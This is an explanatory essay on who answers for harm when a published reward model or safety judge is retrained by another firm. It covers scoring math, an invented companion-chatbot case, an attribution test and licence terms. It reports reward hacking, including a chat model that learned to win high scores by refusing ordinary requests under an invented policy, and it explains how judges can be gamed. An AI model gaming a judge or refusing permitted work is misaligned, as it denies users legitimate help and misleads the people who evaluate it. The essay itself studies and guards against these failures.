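# Accountability when a released reward model or AI judge is retrained by others

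## Reward models, judges and the parties who build on them

A reward model is a language model that scores answers instead of writing them. Developers use it to train other models. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model so that its next answers score higher. "Judge" is the general word for any model that evaluates text, including reward models, language models that grade answers in words, and safety classifiers that label content as allowed or not allowed under a policy.

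Many developers publish their judges. Anyone can download one, retrain it to reward different things, and use the result to train, filter or certify another AI system. If that system later hurts someone, both the firm that built the judge and the firm that retrained it helped shape the verdicts behind the harm, and it is not obvious which of them should be held accountable. The answer depends largely on how judges work and what the second firm changed.

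### How a judge learns from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a whole dataset contains many thousands of such picks. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard way of turning them into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the stronger answer usually, but not always, wins the comparison. With r(a) for the score of answer a:

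P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as a pulls ahead.

To build the judge, developers start from an existing language model, the base model, and add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They then adjust the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to make the following quantity small on average over all the comparisons:

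loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the judge already scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises further above the chosen one's.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The chatbot could advise her to speak to her doctor first (answer *a*) or warmly assure her that she knows herself best (answer *b*). If a judge's score for *a* is 1.5 points higher than its score for *b*, it gives a probability of 0.82 that *a* is better. Someone then retrains the judge on comparisons in which people picked answers like *b*. On such a pair, the loss starts at 1.70, and training adjusts the judge's weights to reduce it. If *a* ends up 0.5 points below *b*, the probability that *a* is better has fallen to 0.38 and the loss on the pair to 0.47. Both rounds of training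 use the same procedure, but on different comparisons.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a cut-off that separates acceptable from unacceptable answers under one judge may be wrong after retraining, even for topics the new comparisons didn't cover.

A scalar reward model returns a number without giving reasons. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this design "discriminative" and criticizes it for not using the language model's ability to generate text. A generative judge takes instructions on how to judge, the prompt and one or more answers, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict. The simplest version is a general-purpose language model with no special training, given a carefully worded request.

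Safety classifiers have a narrower task. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, which labels prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The types of model can overlap. For example, one version of Qwen3Guard is a generative model that works as a classifier by writing its label out as text.

### What developers do with a judge

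The first use of a judge is as a signal for training another model, called the "policy model" (the term is unrelated to written content policies). For InstructGPT, which made this method standard, OpenAI trained the judge on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts, then optimised the policy model against the judge on about 31,000 prompts. A developer can also sample several answers, keep the one the judge scores highest and train the policy model on that. Both methods build the judge's preferences into the policy model's weights, where they remain after the developer stops using the judge. A user may therefore be injured by the effects of a judge that played no part in the conversation.

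Training against a judge also exposes the judge's mistakes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as policy models grow more capable, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that a generative judge reduces the problem without removing it. Policy models therefore learn some behaviour that neither the judge's builder nor whoever modified it wanted.

A judge can also work as a live filter. The chatbot drafts a reply, the judge scores or labels it, and the surrounding software blocks it if the verdict is bad. The Qwen Team built one version of Qwen3Guard to check a reply while the chatbot is still producing it, so the operator can stop the reply partway. They used another version as a training signal. Unlike a training signal, a filter judges the very reply that the user received, and the operator can keep a record of the verdict as evidence.

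Finally, a judge can supply a published safety score. The best-known public example is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The official test puts 12,000 confidential prompts to an AI system, and an ensemble of judges marks whether each response violates the benchmark's standard (*AILuminate*, 2025). The share of violations determines a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". A system earns "Good", for instance, if its share is between half and one and a half times that of a reference system. Some of these judges are open ones that MLCommons retrained for the purpose, and MLCommons still advertises a "tuned ensemble of safety evaluation models". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites "Very Good" and "Good" ratings as evidence that frontier models behave safely in ordinary use, while noting that safety fell for every model tested under deliberate attack.

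MLCommons's precautions show what can go wrong with such scores. It reports that errors by the judges are the largest source of error it has observed. It keeps the exact composition of the ensemble secret because a developer with the same judges could use them to filter its system's outputs and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe. It also requires an advertised system to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the system it tested. Developers that break this rule can lose the use of MLCommons's trademarks or be permanently banned. These precautions do not bind a company that downloads a judge, retrains it and grades its own product.

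### Three ways to change what a judge rewards

Further training is the deepest change, because it alters the weights. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OpenAssistant's open reward model. Both had trained on general data about answer quality, and the later version had also trained on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score. Other features being equal, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one in the earlier version and 2.09 points higher in the later version. The later version agreed with the human choices on 74% of the pairs in the dataset, up from 57% for the earlier version.

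That average includes the 8% of pairs on which the earlier version agreed with the human choice and the later one did not, even though the later one had trained on those comparisons. The model is small by current standards, at 435 million parameters, and the dataset is noisy, so the figure may not carry over to newer judges. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a modifier can retrain a judge for one value without changing any of its other verdicts. The experiment made the judge more protective, but the same method would presumably make it less protective if the comparisons favoured something else.

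The mix of examples matters as well as their content. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in the training data, Qwen3Guard became more permissive and moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. (The same report later describes its strict version as the one with extra safe examples, which is hard to square with this, so the sensitivity is better established than its direction.)

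A modifier can give a judge a new policy or rubric without changing its weights. Several recent judges are designed for this, including OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, which classifies text under whatever policy the user supplies, and NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025), which scores an answer against a principle the user writes. The new text may have only a limited effect on the verdicts, however. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered safety policies. One policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe; another classed even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a multilingual test set, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when following the new policies would have changed more than 15%. They also did about as well on the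 standard policy without being shown it.

When Alloula and colleagues gave the judges the same altered definitions but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. So the judges could follow the instructions, and the obstacle seems to be what earlier training taught them about safety. Some judges adapted much better than others, so this may not hold for every model that accepts a written policy. But a company that rewrites the policy may still be applying values that the original developer trained in, which gives it a reason to retrain if it wants different ones. OpenAI gives another reason to retrain in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading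 judge.

The easiest change is to move the threshold at which a score becomes a verdict. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Switching modes changes no weights but greatly affects how well the judge matches other people's standards. On ToxicChat, a public set of prompts, the largest text-generating version had an F1 score, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, strict mode did better, scoring 91.4 against 76.0. The filtering platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets the operator set both the sensitivity threshold and the list of forbidden categories for each request. Anyone who later wants to know why a reply got through would need the settings for that request as well as the model.

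The same threshold can also have a different effect when the reward model changes. Revel and colleagues found that scores ran from −6.9 to 7.1 in the earlier version of their reward model and from −8.5 to 6.2 in the later one. A modifier who retrains a judge and keeps the old threshold may change the filter's strictness without knowing it.

### The parties

Five parties are involved when a released judge is retrained and used. The base model's maker trains a general language model, and the original provider turns it into a judge and releases it. These two are often separate firms. For example, NVIDIA built the principle-scoring judge mentioned above on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Qwen Team. The modifier retrains the released judge to reflect other values. The deployer, which may be the same company as the modifier, offers the public a system trained or filtered with the judge. The affected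 person is harmed by their own or someone else's use of that system, and usually has no contract with any of the other parties except perhaps the deployer.

In the EU's AI Act, "provider" is a legal status with its own duties. The original provider of a judge may or may not have that status.

Discussions of harm from AI also tend to confuse responsibility, accountability and liability. A party has responsibility for a harm if its own choices contributed to it and it could reasonably have chosen otherwise. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify those choices to someone who can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate the injured person or bear another legal sanction, and the law sometimes imposes it on parties who did nothing wrong. A firm can have any one of these without the others. For example, an original provider might bear some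 responsibility for a foreseeable misuse of its judge without owing anyone compensation.

### The running case (invented)

The following case is invented, though each step in it uses a technique that developers already use.

A laboratory trains a judge, J, on comparisons that favour honest and safe answers. J is a scalar reward model built on another firm's open base model. The laboratory publishes J's weights and documentation that recommends a cut-off score below which a reply counts as unsafe.

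A company that sells a companion chatbot, which people talk to for friendship and comfort, downloads J. It finds that J gives low scores to many of the affectionate replies its customers like. So it collects 20,000 comparisons in which its raters picked the warmer reply, the one more likely to keep the conversation going, and continues J's training on them to produce J2. The company doesn't intend to change how the judge scores medical advice and doesn't check whether the retraining has done so.

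The company, which is both modifier and deployer, then uses J2 in all three roles. It trains its chatbot to produce replies that score highly on J2. It runs J2 as a live filter on those replies and keeps the cut-off that the laboratory recommended for J. It also has J2 grade a set of test conversations, and advertises the result as "97% of replies rated safe by J".

A woman who has talked to the chatbot every evening for months writes that she feels well and wants to stop taking her prescribed medicine. The chatbot replies that she knows herself best and that it will be there for her whatever she decides. J would have scored this reply below the cut-off, and 1.5 points lower than a reply telling her to see her doctor. J2 scores it half a point higher than the doctor reply, and it passes the filter. She stops taking the medicine and is in hospital within weeks. When her family looks for someone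 to hold accountable, they can find mention of only one judge, J.

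## Tracing a retrained judge's verdicts to provider and modifier

Three firms trained J2 in turn: the base model's maker, the laboratory that built J and the company that retrained J. Researchers have compared real reward models across stages like these, and an investigator could do the same with J2 to find out whose training produced a given verdict. Who should answer for that verdict also depends on what each firm knew and could have prevented.

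### What the base model leaves behind

A judge inherits some of its values from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared 10 leading reward models with downloadable weights, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. For each version, the model scored every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the answer, which produced a complete ranking of possible answers. The researchers then checked where words from two lists made by psychologists ranked. One list covers "agency" (freedom, success, ability) and "communion" (love, family, friendship). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty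 and sanctity.

The Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based judges did. The pattern flipped when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just a habit of scoring certain words highly. The researchers class the effect as medium (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about four tenths of a standard deviation between the averages). The Gemma-based judges' ten highest-scoring answers included on average five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based judges. When one developer trained a judge on each base model with the same comparisons, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

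Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the base models assign to these words, even in the raw versions, before any training as assistants. They also trained their own judges on small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed open. The Llama and Gemma judges came close together only with about 100,000 comparisons or more, and judges built on Qwen did not converge with either of them even then. Another team's Llama and Gemma judges still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

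One-word answers are very different from medical advice, and the judges that the researchers trained themselves had only two or three billion parameters. The figure of 100,000 also doesn't carry over directly to the running case, because the comparisons in these experiments covered general answer quality, while the companion company's 20,000 all favoured warmth and could shift that one value much faster. Still, the base model's maker belongs on the list of contributors. If J's base model already leaned towards communion, some of J2's warmth was there before the laboratory or the company did anything.

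### What retraining changes by accident

There is less evidence on whether retraining a judge for one value affects its other verdicts. The closest evidence is a before-and-after comparison by Revel and colleagues, in which the judge's verdicts on 8% of pairs went from right to wrong.

A good part of the 8% may come from doubtful human labels rather than real damage. GPT-4 Turbo, labelling the same texts separately, agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions got right but on only 47% of the pairs that reversed. The retraining was also broad, so it can't show how far 20,000 comparisons about warmth would shift verdicts on medicine.

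Another result from Revel and colleagues is more relevant to the companion chatbot. When they rewrote texts in a more positive tone, the retrained judge tended to disagree with the human choices more often. A judge may therefore be biased toward cheerful wording before any modifier changes it.

### From the judge's scores to the chatbot's replies

A changed score reaches the user through the chatbot that trains on it. The developer usually wants the policy model π to earn high scores without drifting too far from the model it started as, the reference model π_ref. For a prompt x and a reply y, the goal is to maximise

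average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the judge's score, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative. The developer picks β, which sets how heavily drift counts against a model. Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Its first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy model. (Christian and colleagues use the same result, with β defined the other way up.)

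For two replies *a* and *b* to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(b) / π*(a) = π_ref(b) / π_ref(a) × exp((r(b) − r(a)) / β)

In the running case, *a* is the reply that sends the woman to her doctor and *b* is the reassuring one. J scored *b* 1.5 points below *a*, and J2 scores it 0.5 above, a shift of 2 points. That multiplies the odds of *b* against *a* by e², or 7.4, if β is 1, and by e⁴, or 55, if β is 0.5. Suppose the untrained chatbot writes *a* four times as often as *b*. Counting only these two replies, the share of *b* would be:

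| Chatbot | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a judge | 20% | 20% |
| Trained on J | 5% | 1% |
| Trained on J2 | 29% | 40% |

Training on J would have made the harmful reply rarer than before. The company's retraining more than reversed that effect. Its choice of β also matters, since halving β raises the harmful reply's share from 29% to 40% with no change to the judge. Retraining that doubled all of J's score differences would have the same effect as halving β, so a modifier can strengthen a judge's influence without meaning to.

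Real training only approaches this optimum, and some developers leave out the KL term. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring reply, so even a tiny difference in score can decide which reply the model gives. The highest-scoring reply may also be one nobody thought to test.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on judges of different kinds. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold standard" to stand in for what the developer really wants. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. They then trained three chat models on the smaller judges' scores and had the gold standard grade the results.

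The judges that returned only a score failed at every size. Most of the chat models eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. This exploitation of a judge's errors is called reward hacking. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall, though larger judges delayed it.

Generative judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do much better, since chat models trained on them also scored very well with the gold standard. But a Llama model trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to get high scores by refusing requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented policy against such essays and added a note praising its refusal. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so outputs they inspected, and gpt-oss-120b kept rewarding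 it even after they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares answers for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, this small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal that chat models could exploit the judges. On a fixed set of answers, where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard, the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter generative judge scored 85.9. Giving the larger judge a written rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, but chat models still exploited it.

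J2 returns only a score, so a chatbot trained on it for long enough would probably pick up behaviour that neither the laboratory nor the company wanted. The company decided how long to train the chatbot and chose to check it against J2. A chatbot trained this way is almost certain to get a high mark from J2, so the company's "97% of replies rated safe" would be very weak evidence of safety even if the company had named the right judge.

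### An attribution test

An investigator who has the base model, J and J2 can run all three on the same material. Suppose doctors prepare 1,000 pairs of replies to messages about health and agree on the safer reply in each pair. A model fails on a pair if it rates the less safe reply higher. With invented counts, the base model fails on 300 pairs, J on 80 and J2 on 260. J2's 260 failures break down as follows:

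| Base model | J | J2 | Pairs | Likely origin of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 40 | In the base model, and the laboratory did not correct it |
| Correct | Fails | Fails | 20 | The laboratory's training |
| Fails | Correct | Fails | 90 | The company's retraining undid the laboratory's correction |
| Correct | Correct | Fails | 110 | The company's retraining |

J already had 60 of the failures, and retraining added 200. Comparing only the totals for J and J2 would understate the number added, because retraining also fixed 20 of J's failures, so the totals differ by 180. The woman's exchange is one of the 200, since J scored the doctor reply higher and J2 scored it lower.

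The base model's results are the weakest part of the test. A base model has no scoring layer, so the investigator has to compare the probabilities it gives to the two replies or prompt it to choose the better one. Longer replies tend to have lower probabilities regardless of content, which the investigator would need to correct for. J and J2 are much easier to compare because they return the same kind of score.

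The filter's failure is even easier to investigate if the company has kept the reply, which J would have blocked and J2 let through. The fault lay in J2's ranking. The company never adjusted the old cut-off for J2, but doing so would not have fixed the problem, because J2 scored the harmful reply above the doctor reply. Any cut-off that blocked the harmful reply would have blocked the doctor reply as well.

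The test is less conclusive about the chatbot's training, because it measures verdicts on prepared pairs, and Liu and colleagues show that such verdicts poorly predict what a chatbot learns. A better test would train one chatbot with J and another with J2 and compare them, but this takes a lot of computing. A full training run by Liu and colleagues took around 120 hours on 32 high-end processors, with another 32 to run the judge if it was generative.

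Even then, the size of J2's contribution depends on what the company would have done otherwise. In the example with β at 1, the share of harmful replies was 29% with J2, 5% with J and 20% with no judge. If the company would have used J unchanged, its retraining made the reply almost six times as likely. If it would have used no judge, J2 made the reply about one and a half times as likely. An investigator can't determine from the models which of these the company would have done.

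The count of 200 also doesn't prove that the retraining data alone was to blame, because the same 20,000 comparisons might have done less damage to a more robust judge. An investigator could retrain several other judges on them, with different random starting points, and check whether their medical verdicts also collapsed. If only J's did, then J's fragility, which the laboratory created, was also a cause.

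### Grounds for dividing responsibility

Causal contribution alone can't settle who is responsible, because too many people helped cause the harm, including the raters who picked the warmer replies and the base model's maker. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that a workable framework has to establish who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. It covers regulated businesses that use AI agents, and would hold those businesses primarily responsible while bringing their suppliers within regulation. Microsoft, a large supplier, funded the work. The same grounds make sense for AI judges, with foreseeability and benefit added.

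The company had by far the most control. It chose the comparisons, the strength of training, the cut-off and the wording of the advertisement. The laboratory decided whether to publish J's weights, what to test and what warnings to give, but it lost control of J once the company had downloaded it.

Knowledge was more evenly split. The laboratory knew what J had trained on and where it was weak, and the company knew that its customers were looking for comfort and that some would be ill. Reed and colleagues describe the same split in AI supply chains generally and conclude that no single party has a complete picture.

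Foreseeability covers what a careful party would have realised, whether or not the actual party did. The company should have foreseen that raters who favour the reply most likely to keep a conversation going will often favour agreement, and that some users will mention their health over months of nightly conversation. The laboratory could expect somebody to retrain J for tone, since it published J for others to use, but it could hardly have predicted this product. It would be more accountable if its own tests had shown that light retraining spoils J's medical verdicts and it had not disclosed this.

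Benefit seems the weakest ground. The company earns subscriptions from the chatbot and the laboratory gains reputation from J, but profiting from a product isn't a fault. It is a better reason for making someone share the cost of a harm than for blaming them. (Legal causation and joint liability follow their own rules, which differ between the EU and the United States.)

On balance, the company bears most of the moral responsibility, mainly because it could easily have found the problem. The attribution test works as well before launch as after an injury, and scoring 1,000 pairs with J and J2 requires little besides the doctors' time.

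### What each party can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A firm generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps the parties they deal with, but often nobody further away. Managing risk requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many chains no party knows enough about both.

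Cobbe and colleagues were writing mainly about AI that customers rent as an online service. With a downloaded judge, the company can test J as thoroughly as it likes, which a customer of an online service often cannot do. The laboratory knows less than a service provider would, since it has no usage logs and may not know who its users are. It also cannot push out a correction. Cobbe and colleagues suggest identity checks on customers and monitoring for misuse, but these depend on the provider running the model. The woman's family knows the least, since the only judge they have heard of is J.

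Outside researchers don't know much more. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. They still describe the links between AI organisations as sparsely documented, and their coverage is best around the large model developers. A small company that downloads and retrains a judge doesn't sign a deal or issue a press release, so this kind of map would probably miss it.

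The problem also arises when a modifier changes a judge's written policy but leaves the weights alone. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how model developers and the firms that deploy their models each add standing instructions, often without seeing the other's, so in some supply chains no one can easily see the full set. In tests on six commercial models, the same demographic information led to different outputs depending on whether it appeared in these hidden instructions or in the user's message. An investigator could confirm that such a judge's weights are identical to the original provider's and still miss the change.

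Some of this ignorance is habitual. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI can cause harm but thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." A developer of translation demos held the client who deploys the service ultimately responsible. Even a technical lead whose firm sold directly to users was glad to have programme managers between him and the users.

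Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. A scalar reward model is highly modular, since a developer can use it without asking whose preferences produced the scores.

The sample was small (27 people, 26 of whom identified as men), and the interviews took place before today's market in judges existed. The interviews also record how much control people believed they had, which may be less than they really had. One participant's team had removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying individuals. The team knew that others could still build such a system, but with more difficulty. The laboratory could do something comparable by publishing a set of medical test pairs with J and asking anyone who retrains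 it to run them again. Widder and Nafus call this approach strengthening the interfaces between modules. They also consider a more modest option, in which each firm adds what it knows to documents that travel with the model, and a more radical one, which gives up modularity and builds each system with the people it will affect.

### Whether a deliberate change of values relieves the original provider

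The laboratory has an obvious defence. It trained J to favour safe answers, and J as released would have blocked the reply that put the woman in hospital. Another firm then paid raters to retrain J to favour different answers. Few people blame a brake manufacturer when a garage removes the brakes from a car.

That defence is strong when the modifier meant to change the verdict that did the harm. If the company had set out to make J2 approve of people stopping their medicine, it would be almost entirely responsible, unless the laboratory had known of the plan and helped. But the company meant to change only the tone, and the medical verdicts changed by accident. The company was still much better placed to notice the change, for the reasons above. The laboratory's share of the responsibility depends on what it told people. If its documentation had said that users could retrain J for tone without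 any loss of safety, and it had never tested this, the laboratory would be partly responsible for the company's mistake.

The defence fails for verdicts that the retraining didn't change. In the invented test, 60 of J2's failures were already present in J. If the woman's message had produced one of those, the company's change of values would not have caused it, and it would be odd for the laboratory to escape responsibility because the company had altered a different part of the judge's behaviour. The company would still be responsible for deploying a judge that it hadn't tested.

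It makes more sense to relieve a provider of responsibility verdict by verdict than to end its responsibility whenever someone changes the weights, although this requires evidence about both versions of the judge. A provider might prefer the second rule, which is easier to apply, but it would excuse the provider from a serious defect after even a trivial change. The results of Christian and colleagues also suggest that earlier values can survive tens of thousands of new comparisons.

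### The argument over releasing judges

The main argument for releasing J despite these problems is that people should be able to choose their own standards. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, makes this argument in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it released jointly with OpenAI. Organisations can study the model, modify it and apply their own content policies without adopting OpenAI's. A support forum for people who self-harm and an archive of war crimes, for example, need different rules. Release also helps with accountability, because nobody outside the laboratory could run the attribution test without access to J.

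The argument from choice has a gap, though, because the organisation running the service makes the choice. The woman did not choose J2's standards and had no way of knowing that J2 existed.

The main objection is that release enables misuse. Anyone can negate a scalar judge's score and train a chatbot to write the replies that J rates worst, without retraining J. Careless developers can also train for too long against a published judge, and anyone can use it to search for text that fools it. Liu and colleagues' results give some support to that last worry. Their small Llama model learned to fool judges from a judge that had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which was available because OpenAI had released that model openly. Generative judges trained without that reasoning did not lead to the same success with the gold standard.

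Defenders of release can reply that withholding J would not stop someone determined to misuse a judge. Base models and large sets of comparisons are already public, and Christian and colleagues used them to train working judges, one pair on as few as 13,000 comparisons. The better J is compared with what outsiders could build themselves, the weaker this reply becomes.

A different reply applies to careless users, who might do worse without J, because a judge whose safety training has been damaged may still be safer than one that never had any. The companion company could have trained a judge on its 20,000 comparisons alone, starting from a base model that lacked J's safety training. In the invented test, that base model failed on 300 pairs and J2 failed on 260, and training the base model on warmth might well have led to more failures.

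To guard against text that fools the judge, a developer could publish one judge for training and keep another secret for testing, much as MLCommons hides the make-up of its ensemble. This probably helps, but less than one might hope, because the Llama model's trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which has no public weights and played no part in the Llama model's training.

Release is also permanent. ROOST presents this as a strength, promising a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Permanence protects users from a supplier that changes its terms, but it also means a laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in J cannot recall the copies. Most of its chances to prevent harm therefore come before release.

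The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) advises policymakers to consider how developers release AI systems when deciding who should address the harms. One participant in the study by Widder and Nafus worked for a company that offered its software both as an open-source download and as a download that required an email address. The participant preferred the second version because it let the company identify and contact its users. If the laboratory had collected email addresses in this way, it could have warned the companion company that retraining might spoil J's medical verdicts. The laboratory would have needed a term in J's licence to oblige the companion company to act on the warning.

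## What licences require of those who modify a judge

A licence gives people permission to copy, use or change something, usually on conditions. The laboratory could have used J's licence to require anyone who retrains J to repeat its medical tests or act on its warnings. None of the licences discussed below contains such a requirement. They differ mainly in whether a modifier must preserve safety features, label its changes, or pay if someone sues the original provider.

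### Finding the right licence

Many judges are released under Apache 2.0, an open-source software licence that permits modification and commercial use. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss-safeguard and added a separate usage policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends against building a chatbot directly on the model, but that recommendation isn't a licence condition, and neither is the cut-off that the laboratory recommends for J.

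NVIDIA has released judges under at least three licences. Its own Open Model License covers Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM, which NVIDIA developed from a descendant of Meta's Llama 3.3. For the judge that helped train Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA started from a Qwen3 model and used Apache 2.0. It did the same for the judge that helped train Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA (2026) published in March. The judge that helped train Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) published on 4 June, carries a newer licence, OpenMDW-1.1.

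An investigator therefore needs the licence for the exact model, and the label on a download site may be wrong. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) gives the example of a model from the Chinese institute BAAI, whose listing had at times named a different licence from the one in its files. It also notes that NVIDIA's move to OpenMDW covered future releases and did not automatically change the terms of earlier models.

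### How NVIDIA's terms changed

In the October 2025 version of its Open Model License, NVIDIA (2025) let anyone modify its models, sell the results and own the modified versions. Users had to follow NVIDIA's separate "Trustworthy AI" terms, and they automatically lost their rights if they weakened a safety guardrail in a model without a substantially similar replacement. They also had to indemnify NVIDIA, which meant covering the cost if someone sued it over their use of the model. NVIDIA could update the agreement to comply with new laws, and users then had to accept the new version or stop using the model.

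NVIDIA dropped the guardrail clause in stages. In December 2025 NVIDIA (2025) issued a separate licence for its Nemotron models with no guardrail clause and no Trustworthy AI terms. The Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April 2026 has almost the same text. It makes the permission irrevocable, except that users lose it if they sue anyone for copyright or patent infringement over the model or its outputs. A modifier could now weaken a guardrail without losing that permission, but would still have to pay for any resulting claims against NVIDIA because the agreement keeps the indemnity.

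The licence for the Nemotron 3 Ultra judge has no indemnity clause either. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, released the OpenMDW-1.1 licence in May, and NVIDIA adopted it for future models in four families, including Nemotron. Anyone who passes on a model under this licence must keep the licence text and any notices of copyright or origin. The licence ends if they start a copyright or patent lawsuit over the model, and it imposes almost no other conditions.

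| Term | NVIDIA, October 2025 | NVIDIA, April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening a guardrail ends the licence | Yes, unless replaced | No | No | No |
| Rules on acceptable use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duty to mark changes when passing the model on | No | No | Yes | No |
| Modifier indemnifies the original provider | Yes | Yes | Only for warranties or support the modifier offers | No |
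| Lawsuits that end rights | Copyright or patent claims over the model | Copyright or patent claims over the model or its outputs | Patent claims, which end only the patent licence | Copyright or patent claims over the model |

A lawsuit over an injury does not end any of these licences. If the companion company believed a hidden defect in J had caused the harm, it could sue the laboratory and keep using J.

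The Linux Foundation argues for fewer conditions partly on practical grounds. In *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), its legal head, Michael Dolan, describes academic researchers who struggled to work out which licence to use for each part of a model release. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* says people can modify and redistribute the models "freely, for any purpose". A service with unusual needs, such as a self-harm support forum, can therefore loosen a safety classifier without worrying about breaching a guardrail clause. But a provider that adopts OpenMDW gives up the contractual power to make a careless modifier keep the safety features or pay for removing them.

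On 13 August 2026, Dolan submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which decides whether licences meet its Open Source Definition. The OSI had not approved it by the end of the month, when Dolan and the reviewers were still discussing it. Some of them disagreed about what "software freedom" means, and much of the dispute was about the clause on copyright lawsuits. Richard Fontana, in *For Approval*, asked whether open-source developers who sue because a model copied their work should lose the right to use that model and its code. Dolan answered that they could still sue and win damages, but shouldn't be able to use a model while arguing in court that it is unlawful.

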